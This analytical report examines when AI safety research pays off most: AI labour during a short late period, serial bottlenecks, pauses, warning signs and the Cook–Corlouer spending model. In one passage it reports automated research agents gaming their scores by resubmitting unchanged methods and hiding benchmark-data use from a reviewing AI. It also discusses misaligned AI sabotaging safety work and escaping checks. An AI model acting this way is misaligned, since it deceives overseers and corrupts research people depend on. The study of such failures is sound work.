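| Share of AI labour on safety | AI researchers | Equivalent months, k = 0.5 | Equivalent months, k = 0.3 |
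|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 12.6 | 7.1 |
| 50 percent | 50,000 | 27.5 | 11.3 |

If only 0.1 percent of AI labour goes to safety, as Cotra fears, AI adds hardly anything to safety research, whatever k is. If half goes to safety, three months of research equal more than two years of work by the present field at k = 0.5, and a little less than one year at k = 0.3. A three-month late period can therefore produce more research than its length suggests, but only if a company gives up much of its own progress.

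### Steps that more labour does not shorten

The formula assumes that enough researchers can always make up for lost time. That assumption fails for problems with what Ord calls serial depth. In Cotra's example, 100 AIs work in parallel on a deep theoretical problem, but if the solution takes four insights, they still have to find them one after another.

Experiments take time as well. A training run on a given set of processors takes as long however many researchers are waiting for the result. The AI researchers also need processors to run on, so using more of them may leave fewer processors for experiments. Factories have to make protective equipment and medicines, which takes time too. AI might find a good agreement between the United States and China, but officials from both countries would probably still have to meet, discuss it and ratify it.

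Even a small share of steps that AI cannot speed up matters in a short late period. If such steps take up 10 percent of a 12-month research programme, or 1.2 months, AI has to do the rest six times as fast for the programme to fit into three months. If they take up 20 percent, AI has to do the rest 16 times as fast. At 25 percent, the fixed steps alone fill the three months, so the programme cannot fit however fast AI does the rest.

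Human review may be the hardest of these limits to deal with, because removing it has its own risk. Cotra points out that checking everything AI does slows the research down, but stopping the checks may give AI the chance to take over. Suppose 600 people can each properly check the work of ten AI researchers. Any AI researchers beyond the first 6,000 produce results that nobody has checked, so the k of their labour is zero for work that people can rely on.

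In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that some types of research are harder to review than others. Work that aims to raise a measured score is easy to check. Ordinary experimental science is harder, but researchers broadly agree on what counts as a good experiment. Conceptual research, such as work on how AI far more capable than any existing system might behave, is hardest because experts often disagree about which work is good. Carlsmith thinks automating experimental research first could help people automate conceptual research safely.

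### What automated researchers have done so far

The best results come from research where success is measured by a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known problems to fix in small language models, including deception, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's false belief. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked.

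Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests. Each benchmark score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so it was zero if at least one benchmark showed no improvement. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

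For all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience contributed 30 ideas on seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

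This comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

Costs matter for anyone saving money for the late period. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a human researcher $150. If an hour of agent work is as useful as an hour of human work, three months of AI labour could match a year of human work for less money. At k = 0.5, this would take four times as many researcher-months but cost about a tenth as much. At k = 0.3, it would take 25 times as many and cost about two thirds as much. These figures leave out the cost of the processors for training. Prices may also be much higher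 in the late period, when everyone wants computing power at once.

The main experiments always used five agents per problem, so they don't give a value for k, but they do provide some evidence about experiments as a bottleneck. Five agents tested about 150 methods in at most 48 hours, so each agent spent at most about 1.6 hours per method on average, including about half an hour of training. If the agents could think instantly, they would have finished each round at most about three times as fast. These models were small, and the limit could be much tighter for systems that take weeks to train.

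The results on human direction are also encouraging. Agents that Chen and colleagues started on a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. But people had selected and validated the benchmarks, which was essential because agents that trained against only one benchmark did not find methods that worked more generally. A second AI reviewed the agents' code to enforce the rules. The researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 records of agents at work. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of benchmark data from the reviewer. This kind of cheating is harder to catch in research with no fixed rules or scores.

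Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, describes a test that used two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents got the central question of each paper, six days to work, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on the research questions.

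If an AI cannot take the next step in a piece of research, running a thousand copies of it may not help much, and k for that step could be close to zero. Two papers are too few to show how common such steps are, and both tested AI from mid-2026, which is weaker than the AI people would use in the late period. The studies do suggest an order in which research becomes automated. If the late period starts before AI is good at open-ended work, that period could include a great deal of research on problems people already know how to measure, and much less on problems they haven't yet defined.

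### Making the late period longer

So far T has depended only on how fast AI improves, but companies and governments could also lengthen it by choosing to slow down. In the formula, doubling T doubles the research. To get the same result from extra labour alone, N would have to rise fourfold at k = 0.5 and tenfold at k = 0.3.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers a pause between when a company can build AGI and when it deploys it widely. He expects safety research to go unusually well at the start of this pause, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". Progress slows again once they run out of easy improvements.

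He represents this with the following rates. Each is the percentage by which a year of safety work reduces the remaining risk of catastrophe.

| Stage | Length | Reduction in risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 0 to 20 years | 5 or 10 percent |
| Start of the pause | 0.3 years | 70 percent |
| Next stage | 1 year | 25 percent |
| Next stage | 5 years | 5 or 10 percent |
| All later years | no limit | 2 percent |

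On these figures, the first 3.6 months of the pause reduce the risk by 30 percent. Before AGI, the same reduction takes seven years at 5 percent a year, or about three and a half years at 10 percent. One month at the start of the pause does as much as nearly two years of earlier work at the 5 percent rate. If these figures are right, they are a strong argument for saving resources for the late period, even if that period is short. But the rates are assumptions. Bostrom explains why progress should speed up and then slow down, but he has no data on how much. A company could reach the 70 percent rate only if it already had the staff and plans to use the system well from the first week.

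The best length of the pause depends on how dangerous AGI would be if someone launched it today. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a scenario in which AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. In that scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 9.4 months if it is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If people could also bring AGI forward, then at an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent it would be best to skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years.

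The advice to hurry depends on whose interests count. Bostrom's model includes only people alive now, many of whom will die of old age or disease if superintelligence comes too late to save them, so each year of delay does great harm in the model. He leaves future generations for later work, and including them could justify a much longer wait. The windfall doesn't depend on whose interests count, so someone who rejects the advice to hurry could still accept that the months just after AGI are the most productive for safety research.

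If it became clear that AI was about to go from automating AI research to vastly superhuman ability within a year, Cotra would want the world to take ten or twenty years instead. She prefers many small steps to one long pause followed by a jump. She thinks of a pause as a matter of degree, since a company can put any share of its AI labour into making AI more capable. It may be worth letting AI improve a little further, especially in skills such as biodefence, if that makes it more useful for protection and still leaves it controllable.

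Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Adding that time to a one-year late period would double or triple the research done in it. Achieving the same increase by adding researchers instead would take four to nine times as many at k = 0.5, and 10 to 39 times as many at k = 0.3. If the extra time came before the late period, it would mainly add a year or two of early work.

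### Objections to relying on a pause

A company that pauses alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Bostrom finds this the most attractive type of pause because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when the late period begins. An extra month would lengthen a three-month late period by a third, but a one-year late period by only a twelfth.

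Governments could impose a longer pause, but it could go wrong in more ways. Developers might move to countries with fewer rules or work in secret. An exemption for national security might shift the research to the military, where fewer people could see it. An international ban would need strict enforcement to stop countries from cheating, and Bostrom worries that such enforcement could make the ban permanent or help create a totalitarian system.

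A pause could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If people stop training advanced AI but keep improving processors and algorithms, they can use all the improvements at once when the pause ends. Bostrom thinks this could lead to explosive progress that is more dangerous than steady progress. In that case, the pause would have added time before the late period but shortened the late period itself.

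Even a successful pause helps only if somebody uses it for safety research. Wiblin suggested that governments might require companies to devote a fixed share of their computing to safety. Cotra replied that such a law would be hard to write, because somebody has to decide what counts as safety research, and regulators don't have enough people with the technical knowledge to check.

People may also be unable to trust the AI at all, because misaligned AI might do useful work on AI capabilities but deliberately do bad work on safety. Cotra is fairly optimistic that monitoring early systems and restricting what they can do would still let people get useful work out of them. If not, N falls to the number of human researchers. A year's pause would then produce only a year of human work, slightly less than the earlier table gives for three months with a tenth of one company's AI labour at k = 0.5.

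Finally, a pause has to come at the right time. Bostrom warns that if people pause too early, they may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help. If they wait until the danger is obvious, a fast takeoff may leave them no time to agree on a pause.

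## Fast takeoff as a loss of warning

Anyone who plans to pause AI development once the danger is obvious needs to see the danger in time. Likewise, anyone who saves money for research in the late period needs to realise that the period has begun, or is about to begin, while the money can still buy something useful. A fast takeoff could arrive without that warning. Early work would then be worth more, even if the late period was long enough, in principle, for a lot of research.

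### What a warning does

A funder who learns that transformative AI is close can start spending their savings. People who used to ignore the problem may begin to work on it or fund it. If the warning comes from a real system, researchers can also see what they have to make safe, so more of their work is relevant. A single event may have only some of these effects. A confidential briefing from a leading company might persuade a funder to spend while the public remains unaware. An accident with a popular product might alarm the public without giving anyone a better idea of when transformative AI will arrive.

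A warning can also fail, because it helps only if something reveals the danger, people recognise it, and they act in time. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success given that the previous one succeeded, all three succeed about half the time.

Delay matters more when takeoff is fast. Suppose funders and companies need three months to get from the first clear sign to the first useful work. That delay uses up a quarter of a year-long late period, but all of a three-month one. They can avoid this loss if they see the late period coming early enough. With six months' notice, they could use all of a three-month late period. If they recognise a nine-month late period only after four months, they have two months left once they are ready.

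### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes the best-known argument that no clear warning will come. It begins with a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke. In later versions, students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when beside two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone acts calm and takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

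A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no equivalent of a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what a particular sign means. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, quotes him as saying that people who won't act under these conditions will at best act too late to help much, and in the average case will not act until it is essentially over.

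He also argues that experts are bad at noticing how close a technology is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. People outside the leading project know even less. Researchers at the frontier always find their own work hard, so they cannot judge from its difficulty how close they are.

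Yudkowsky picked these two examples because the forecasts failed, and he grants that many people who said "fifty years" were right. The nuclear case also shows that some people do get a warning. He writes that Fermi could see how to build the reactor by the last three months before it ran, while most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. A funder in close contact with the leading AI companies might therefore get a useful warning that the public does not.

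### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson took nearly the opposite view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He expected concrete signs of AI's problems to appear before it was too late to deal with them. Car crashes, for example, are small and frequent, so engineers could wait until they saw some before working on prevention. Engineers do study failures that have never happened, such as everything that could break in a nuclear power plant, but they have a design to examine. Hanson thought that preparing for AI in 2019 might be like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. People who waited would know more and have more to spend.

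Hanson allowed one exception, for a scenario in which AI appeared suddenly, in one place, and nobody could influence it afterwards. The only chance to help would then be beforehand, and if nobody could predict the date either, people would have to start now. Yudkowsky had put this argument to him more than a decade earlier, and Hanson called it "perfectly plausible" for anyone who believed in the scenario. He thought the scenario was possible but believed many people overestimated its probability.

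So the two men largely agree about what a sudden takeoff would imply. They disagree about how sudden, or in Hanson's term "lumpy", progress is likely to be. Hanson gives the example of an AI that is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that is equally likely every year, the chance is half a percent each year, and a century without success doesn't change that. A reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* described the same situation with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up always expects to need another 20 rolls on average, even just before the roll that succeeds.

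If AI instead needs a hundred smaller breakthroughs in sequence, each taking two years on average, the average total is still 200 years, but the standard deviation falls from 200 years to 20. This fits Hanson's description of a process that takes 10 percent more or less time than expected. After ninety breakthroughs, an observer would have a long and fairly precise warning, because they would expect the last ten to take 20 years, give or take about six.

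The observer gets this warning only if they know how many breakthroughs AI needs and count them as they happen. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can know which breakthroughs are missing until nearly all of them have been made. He once asked a panel of leading researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers.

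Hanson trusted experienced researchers to know roughly how far they were from human-level AI, and he put it at least a century away. Many forecasts now centre on the 2030s, so his estimate looks much too confident. That is some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people cannot tell how many steps remain. It does not refute Hanson's separate claim that concrete signs will come before disaster. The incidents of 2026 are a better test of that claim.

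### Choosing a signal in advance

Anyone who wants to delay safety research needs a plan for when to start it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Someone who wants to do nothing yet should be able to produce a schedule showing when each preparation has to start. Hanson made a compatible suggestion to set up a system that tracks how many of the hard problems AI can handle and alerts people when it is time to start.

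Readers of Yudkowsky's essay had similar ideas. One pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. A somewhat arbitrary AI milestone might work as an alarm if a group trained itself to respond to it. Another proposed asking AI researchers what their personal alarm would be, and a third wanted to ask how much notice that alarm would give.

This seems a good answer to Yudkowsky on savings. A funder who already takes the risk seriously does not need the rest of the world to agree before spending. The funder can write down beforehand how much money to release after which results, and then follow the plan even if outsiders dispute what the results mean. But the plan would do little to bring in people who are not yet convinced, because they look to see how others react.

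Early public warnings might also weaken later ones. Hanson compared AI risk to space colonisation, whose enthusiasts had said for fifty years that its time had come, so people had learned to ignore them. He wanted perhaps a dozen people, and at most about a hundred, to keep asking whether it was time to act, without 100,000 fans declaring that it was. This is a much stronger objection to loud early campaigning than to early research. The smoke experiment suggests campaigning might also help, since a few people who visibly take a sign seriously might make it easier for others to do so. Neither argument includes evidence about how people respond to repeated warnings about AI.

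### Who does the research if nobody else is alarmed

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022) that in a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022. People who already care about that risk would then do most of the alignment research that ever gets done. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems first appear in weaker commercial systems, and companies work on them because they want their products to behave well.

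How much warning there is affects which research is worth doing early. If no warning comes, researchers should try to solve the technical problem, since few others will. If companies will join the work after a warning, early researchers should look for the parts those companies will neglect. Shlegeris had come to think that companies would use simple versions of some well-known safety proposals anyway. For instance, a company that already relies on AI to answer questions will use it to help judge the next system's answers.

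The 1/W rule gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose all early work amounts to one unit, and the people who are already worried do one more unit in the late period, which is equally long whether or not the warning succeeds. If a successful warning brings in newcomers who do another 98 units, total work is 100 units with the warning and 2 without it. The marginal value of early work is therefore 50 times as high if the warning fails.

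That is about the same as the earlier ratio of 50 to 1, which compared a fast takeoff with a slow one. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's slow takeoff, most of the extra work also came from public alarm, so much of the benefit they saw came from the warning rather than the extra time. Most of that benefit could be lost if companies kept a slow takeoff secret, and people could still get some of it in a fast takeoff if they saw it coming.

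### A spending model with a fire alarm

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the model that deals most directly with savings and warnings. In it, one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year, the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. In the main results, which assume no alarm, the best schedule usually spends between 5 and 35 percent of the fund a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3 percent.

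The model has these parts:

1. Money (M) grows with investment returns and falls with spending. The fund starts at $4 billion and grows by 20 percent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 percent.
2. Research (R) changes each year by xᵑ × Rᵅ + λR, where x is yearly spending on research. The exponent η is 0.3, so doubling the spending produces only 23 percent more new research. The exponent α measures how far existing research helps to produce more, and they set it to zero. The last term makes old research lose about 3 percent of its value a year (λ = −0.03).
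3. Influence (I) follows a similar rule, with an exponent of 0.2 on spending. It fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years, and gets more expensive as other groups compete for it.
4. Preparedness combines the two: S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ). The weight γ sets the importance of research. The number ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other, and at their value of 0.3 the funder needs some of both.
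5. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given time is 1 / (1 + exp(−l(S − S₀))), an S-shaped success curve. S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. (Cook and Corlouer's page prints only the part below the fraction line, which would make every probability greater than 1.)

The funder maximises the average chance of success over all possible arrival dates. Later dates count for 2 percent less per year, because another catastrophe might happen first.

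An alarm adds a last stage. When it goes off, the funder learns that AGI is exactly T years away and can spend a share f of the remaining money at a constant rate. Cook and Corlouer set T to half a year and f to 10 percent. They based T on how far a less cautious company would be behind a leading one that had built AGI but was holding it back for safety reasons. The alarm period is therefore partly a pause by the leader, and its length depends on the size of the lead. They chose a low f because the funder might doubt that the alarm was real, have money in investments that are hard to sell, or be unable to make payments fast enough.

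They also assumed different returns in the alarm period:

| Exponent | Before the alarm | During the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Influence spending | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Existing research | 0 | 0.3 |
| Existing influence | 0.3 | 0.3 |

They expected money spent late to buy little research, because only a few highly skilled people, perhaps all inside the leading company, would have the access needed to do it. They expected existing research to help those people more than money would. But they also listed reasons why late spending might work better than early spending, such as a clearer idea of what AGI looks like and a public more open to safety. The inputs are Cook's guesses, and he reports having thought about each for at least five minutes, sometimes only five.

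With these inputs, a six-month alarm during which the funder spends 10 percent of the money raises utility (the discounted chance of success) by 36 percent compared with no alarm. A one-year alarm during which the funder spends 20 percent raises it by 56 percent. Starting with 50 percent more money but no alarm raises it by only 22 percent.

### Mostly a benefit of time

The yearly rate of spending is the same in both alarms, since 10 percent in half a year and 20 percent in a year are both 20 percent a year. The second alarm simply lasts twice as long. To see how much of the benefit comes from time and how much from money, solve the equation for research during the alarm:

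R(end)^0.7 = R(start)^0.7 + 0.7 × T × y^0.05

Here y is yearly spending on research in the alarm period, which equals the money spent divided by T. The research the alarm adds is therefore roughly proportional to T^0.95 × (money spent)^0.05. If T halves, the added research falls by almost half. To make up for this, the funder would have to spend about 520,000 times as much.

This is the earlier formula R = T × Nᵏ with spending in place of researchers and k = 0.05, far below the 0.3 and 0.5 in the earlier tables. If T is one month, about the lead Cotra expects the top company to have, the alarm adds about 18 percent as much research as it does when T is six months.

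Savings have little effect on this result. A funder with $1 million left when the alarm goes off gets about two thirds as much late research as one with $4 billion. Most of the 36 percent gain therefore comes from having a period in which people know what is coming and can still work, rather than from the money saved. If funders can buy large amounts of AI labour in the late period, an exponent of 0.05 is probably much too low, and savings matter more.

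### Why the alarm raised earlier spending

Cook and Corlouer found that, under the best schedule, a funder spends more before an alarm than they would if there were no alarm. They called this result "perhaps unexpected". An alarm gives the funder an extra opportunity to use savings, which might seem like a reason to spend less beforehand.

One possible reason to do research early is that it makes research during the alarm period more productive. Doubling the research that exists when the alarm goes off increases the output of the alarm period by 23 percent. But that output is small compared with the research already done. Cook and Corlouer's figures for past spending imply a starting stock of about 26 units of research, which a six-month alarm with $400 million a year for research would raise to about 28. One extra unit of early research then becomes 1.02 units by the end of the alarm period,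 so this effect makes early research only about 2 percent more valuable.

The low returns to late spending matter much more. The next table compares $1 million saved until the alarm with $1 million spent on research beforehand. It assumes spending of $400 million a year in both periods and the same stock of 26 units. Each figure is the research added by the saved money divided by the research added by the early money. The figures leave out interest and the gradual loss of old research.

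| Exponent on late research spending | 10 percent spendable | 50 percent spendable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 1.3 |

With Cook and Corlouer's inputs (top left), saved money adds a hundredth as much research as early money. Five years of investment returns at 8.5 to 20 percent annually would multiply this by 1.5 to 2.5, but saved money would still add far less research than early money. Saving adds more research only if late money is as productive as early money and the funder can spend half of it, which is the top of the range they considered plausible.

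This explains why the alarm gives the funder so little reason to save, but not why early spending goes up. Early spending may go up because the alarm works like a larger starting fund. Cook and Corlouer found that a richer funder should spend at a higher rate, mainly because it can reach the steep part of the success curve sooner.

A note added in November 2022 appears to contradict the earlier result. It describes a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random instead of using single guesses. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent of the fund a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. The simulation included an alarm, and according to the note, the best rate would probably be higher without one. A footnote suggests that the results differ because the simulation treated money spent late as being as productive as money spent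 early. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where saving is much more attractive.

The effect of losing the warning on early spending therefore depends on how much late spending can achieve. If it can achieve a lot, a funder who expects no warning should save less and spend more now. If it can achieve almost nothing, the funder had little reason to save for a warning anyway, and losing the warning mainly lowers the chance of success.

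### Dollars or millions of dollars

A more basic problem with the comparison between late and early money is that it depends on the unit of money, because the model raises spending to one power before the alarm and to a different power afterwards. Phil Trammell, whose work on the timing of philanthropic spending Cook and Corlouer cite, raised this objection in the comments, and Cook accepted that it was an error. The next table shows the results for the same $400 million a year in three different units.

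| Unit | Yearly spending | Early output (power 0.3) | Alarm output (power 0.05) | Alarm output divided by early output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billions of dollars | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Millions of dollars | 400 | 6.0 | 1.35 | 0.22 |
| Dollars | 400,000,000 | 381 | 2.7 | 0.007 |

These rows describe the same real-world situation, but late research goes from more productive than early research to less than a hundredth as productive. When the unit is billions, the lower exponent even makes late spending look better, because raising a number below 1 to a smaller power gives a larger result. Including the help from existing research reduces the difference between the top and bottom rows from about 180-fold to about 28-fold.

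Cook replied that the error does not affect the main results, because they assume no spending after an alarm. He also thought that his choice of unit avoided the reversal, since the model counts in millions and the fund starts in the thousands of millions. He is right about the reversal, but millions are no more correct a unit than dollars, and the choice still determines how much worse late spending is. The 36 and 56 percent gains both depend on it, as does the comparison of saved and early money, where using dollars would change the 0.01 to 0.001 and the 0.27 to 0.9. The unit does not affect the result that late research depends mostly on time, because that result compares different amounts of late spending with each other.

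Cook proposed fixing this by using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying late output by a constant k. If late spending is 40 percent as productive, for example, k is 0.4. Changing the unit then multiplies early and late output by the same factor, so the comparison between them stays the same. The exponent on existing research also differs between the two periods, so it needs the same fix. In a later comment, Cook called the handling of the alarm "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results.

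He did say that the main results, which come from the version without an alarm, probably recommend too much early spending if there are many good opportunities to spend after an alarm. Losing those opportunities therefore strengthens the case for spending early. This conclusion doesn't depend on the unit used, but nobody can say how large the effect is without corrected results.

The model also leaves out research funded by others, an omission that Cook and Corlouer expected to be its biggest weakness. Its alarm releases the funder's own savings but doesn't bring in anyone else. They acknowledge that if a real warning attracted a great deal of outside work, the timing of the funder's own spending would hardly matter. If it attracted none, the funder would be in the position that Shlegeris describes for a fast takeoff.

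### Counting one effect twice

Cook and Corlouer suggest that someone who expects a slow takeoff with very capable AI tools can represent it as an alarm with high returns to research. The same inputs can describe a fast takeoff, with a small T for a short late period, an f of zero for a missing warning, and low returns for a lack of time to hire people or set up projects. These inputs overlap, so a user may count the same shortage of time more than once.

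Suppose the late period lasts three months and the funder needs one month to respond, which leaves two months for research. Setting T to two months already accounts for this delay, so also reducing f by a third because of it would count the same month twice. Reducing f is justified only if some of the money would go unspent for a separate reason, such as investments that the funder cannot sell in time.

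The overlap also matters when people estimate the value of early work. The invented figures below give the amount of late work in four situations, with early work again equal to one unit. The marginal value of early work is one divided by the total of early and late work.

| | Late work | Marginal value of early work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, warning works | 100 | 0.0099 |
| Slow takeoff, warning fails | 5 | 0.17 |
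| Fast takeoff, warning works | 5 | 0.17 |
| Fast takeoff, warning fails | 0 | 1 |

Compared with a slow takeoff in which the warning works, early work is about 17 times as valuable if the warning fails, and about 17 times as valuable if the late period is short instead. If both happen, early work is 101 times as valuable. Multiplying the two effects as if they were independent gives 283, which is too high because a failed warning and a short late period remove much of the same late work. Once no late work is left, neither can raise the value of early work any further. Modelers can avoid this error by calculating a separate total of late work for each combination of speed and warning, instead of adding a bonus for missing warnings to a ratio that already includes them.

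## How likely an abrupt rise is, and what warnings have come

To use these totals in a decision, a funder needs a probability for each of the four combinations of speed and warning, but nobody seems to have estimated them all. Most work on takeoff speed is about a narrower question, which is whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does much of the research that improves AI, or whether improvements will get harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them. The evidence on this changed a good deal during 2026.

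### When feedback sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an acceleration as self-sustaining if algorithmic efficiency grows at a rising percentage rate while the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. Algorithmic efficiency rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability.

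If A doubles, its percentage growth rate rises only if researchers then produce improvements more than twice as fast as before. Economists express this relationship as an elasticity, here the percentage by which the flow of improvements changes when A rises by 1 percent. The growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above 1. If it is 0.5, doubling A raises the flow of improvements by 41 percent, and the percentage growth rate falls by 29 percent. If it is 1.2, the flow rises 2.3-fold and the growth rate goes up by 15 percent.

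In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1, because ideas become harder to find. AI research has a second route. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI can find better algorithms. The condition becomes

ε(I,A) + ε(I,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

where I is the flow of improvements, C is AI capability, and ε(I,A) is the elasticity of I with respect to A. The first term is the effect that other industries also have, and the product is the new route. Full automation does not guarantee that the sum exceeds 1. AI could do all the research at a company and still make slower progress each year, if improvements became hard enough to find.

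To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI researchers and experiments into a single measure of research effort. The condition can then be written as a product:

return to research × gain in effort from better AI × gain in AI from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. A and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third factor is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The relation between computing power and ECI suggests that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. AI that scores 7 points higher must therefore triple research effort, or raise it by about 15 percent per point.

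Nobody has measured how much effort a point adds, but Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain, which is 9 percent per point, compounded over the 16 points. At this rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a factor of 1.9, less than the factor of 3 required for the feedback to sustain itself.

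Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points was worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. In their formula, this lowers the threshold to 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough.

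Other uncertainties point the opposite way. The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, and labour is only one part of research effort. Effort may also be growing faster than assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew ninefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, the threshold would rise to 31 percent.

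Two members of the team work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In a note on the paper, they call the calibration "very loose" and say the evidence cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

### Speed-ups that level off

Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster. With the 9 percent estimate, each gain in algorithms leads to another 0.56 times as large, so the total is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. Progress could therefore settle at more than double its former pace without becoming self-sustaining, as long as staff and computing kept growing as before. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the 2.3 figure, but it follows from their equations.

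Feedback above the threshold can also weaken. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each cost 1 unit, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total cost from 2 units to 1.1. Further improvements can't bring the total below 1, because the other step still costs 1 unit, so the total gain is always less than twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where people can check results easily, as when it makes existing software run faster.

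More computing power may also be necessary. So far, better algorithms have helped more when models were trained with more computing power. In the extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping a company that lacked the processors to use them. Ord has argued that the cost of using AI is rising exponentially, and that some models cost nearly as much per hour as human workers. Agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments are far cheaper, so how much cost limits research depends on the task.

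Tom Reed (2026) gives a different reason for doubt in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*. He thinks that getting good at solving problems requires a supply of them, and that the only supply is slow, costly interaction with the real world. AI would then have to spread through the economy before it could become superhuman at everything. If he is right, takeoff would be slower, and also easier to see because the public would be using the systems while they improved.

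Cunningham and colleagues consider something in between possible, in which AI progress accelerates on tasks that are easy to check, including optimising AI itself, but much less on other work. This would be awkward for safety research, because AI might rapidly get better at improving itself while still giving little help with the conceptual work that Carlsmith thought hardest to review.

### A doubling at one company

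METR spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, where it had access to internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. It published its assessment on 5 November. According to the summary by Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

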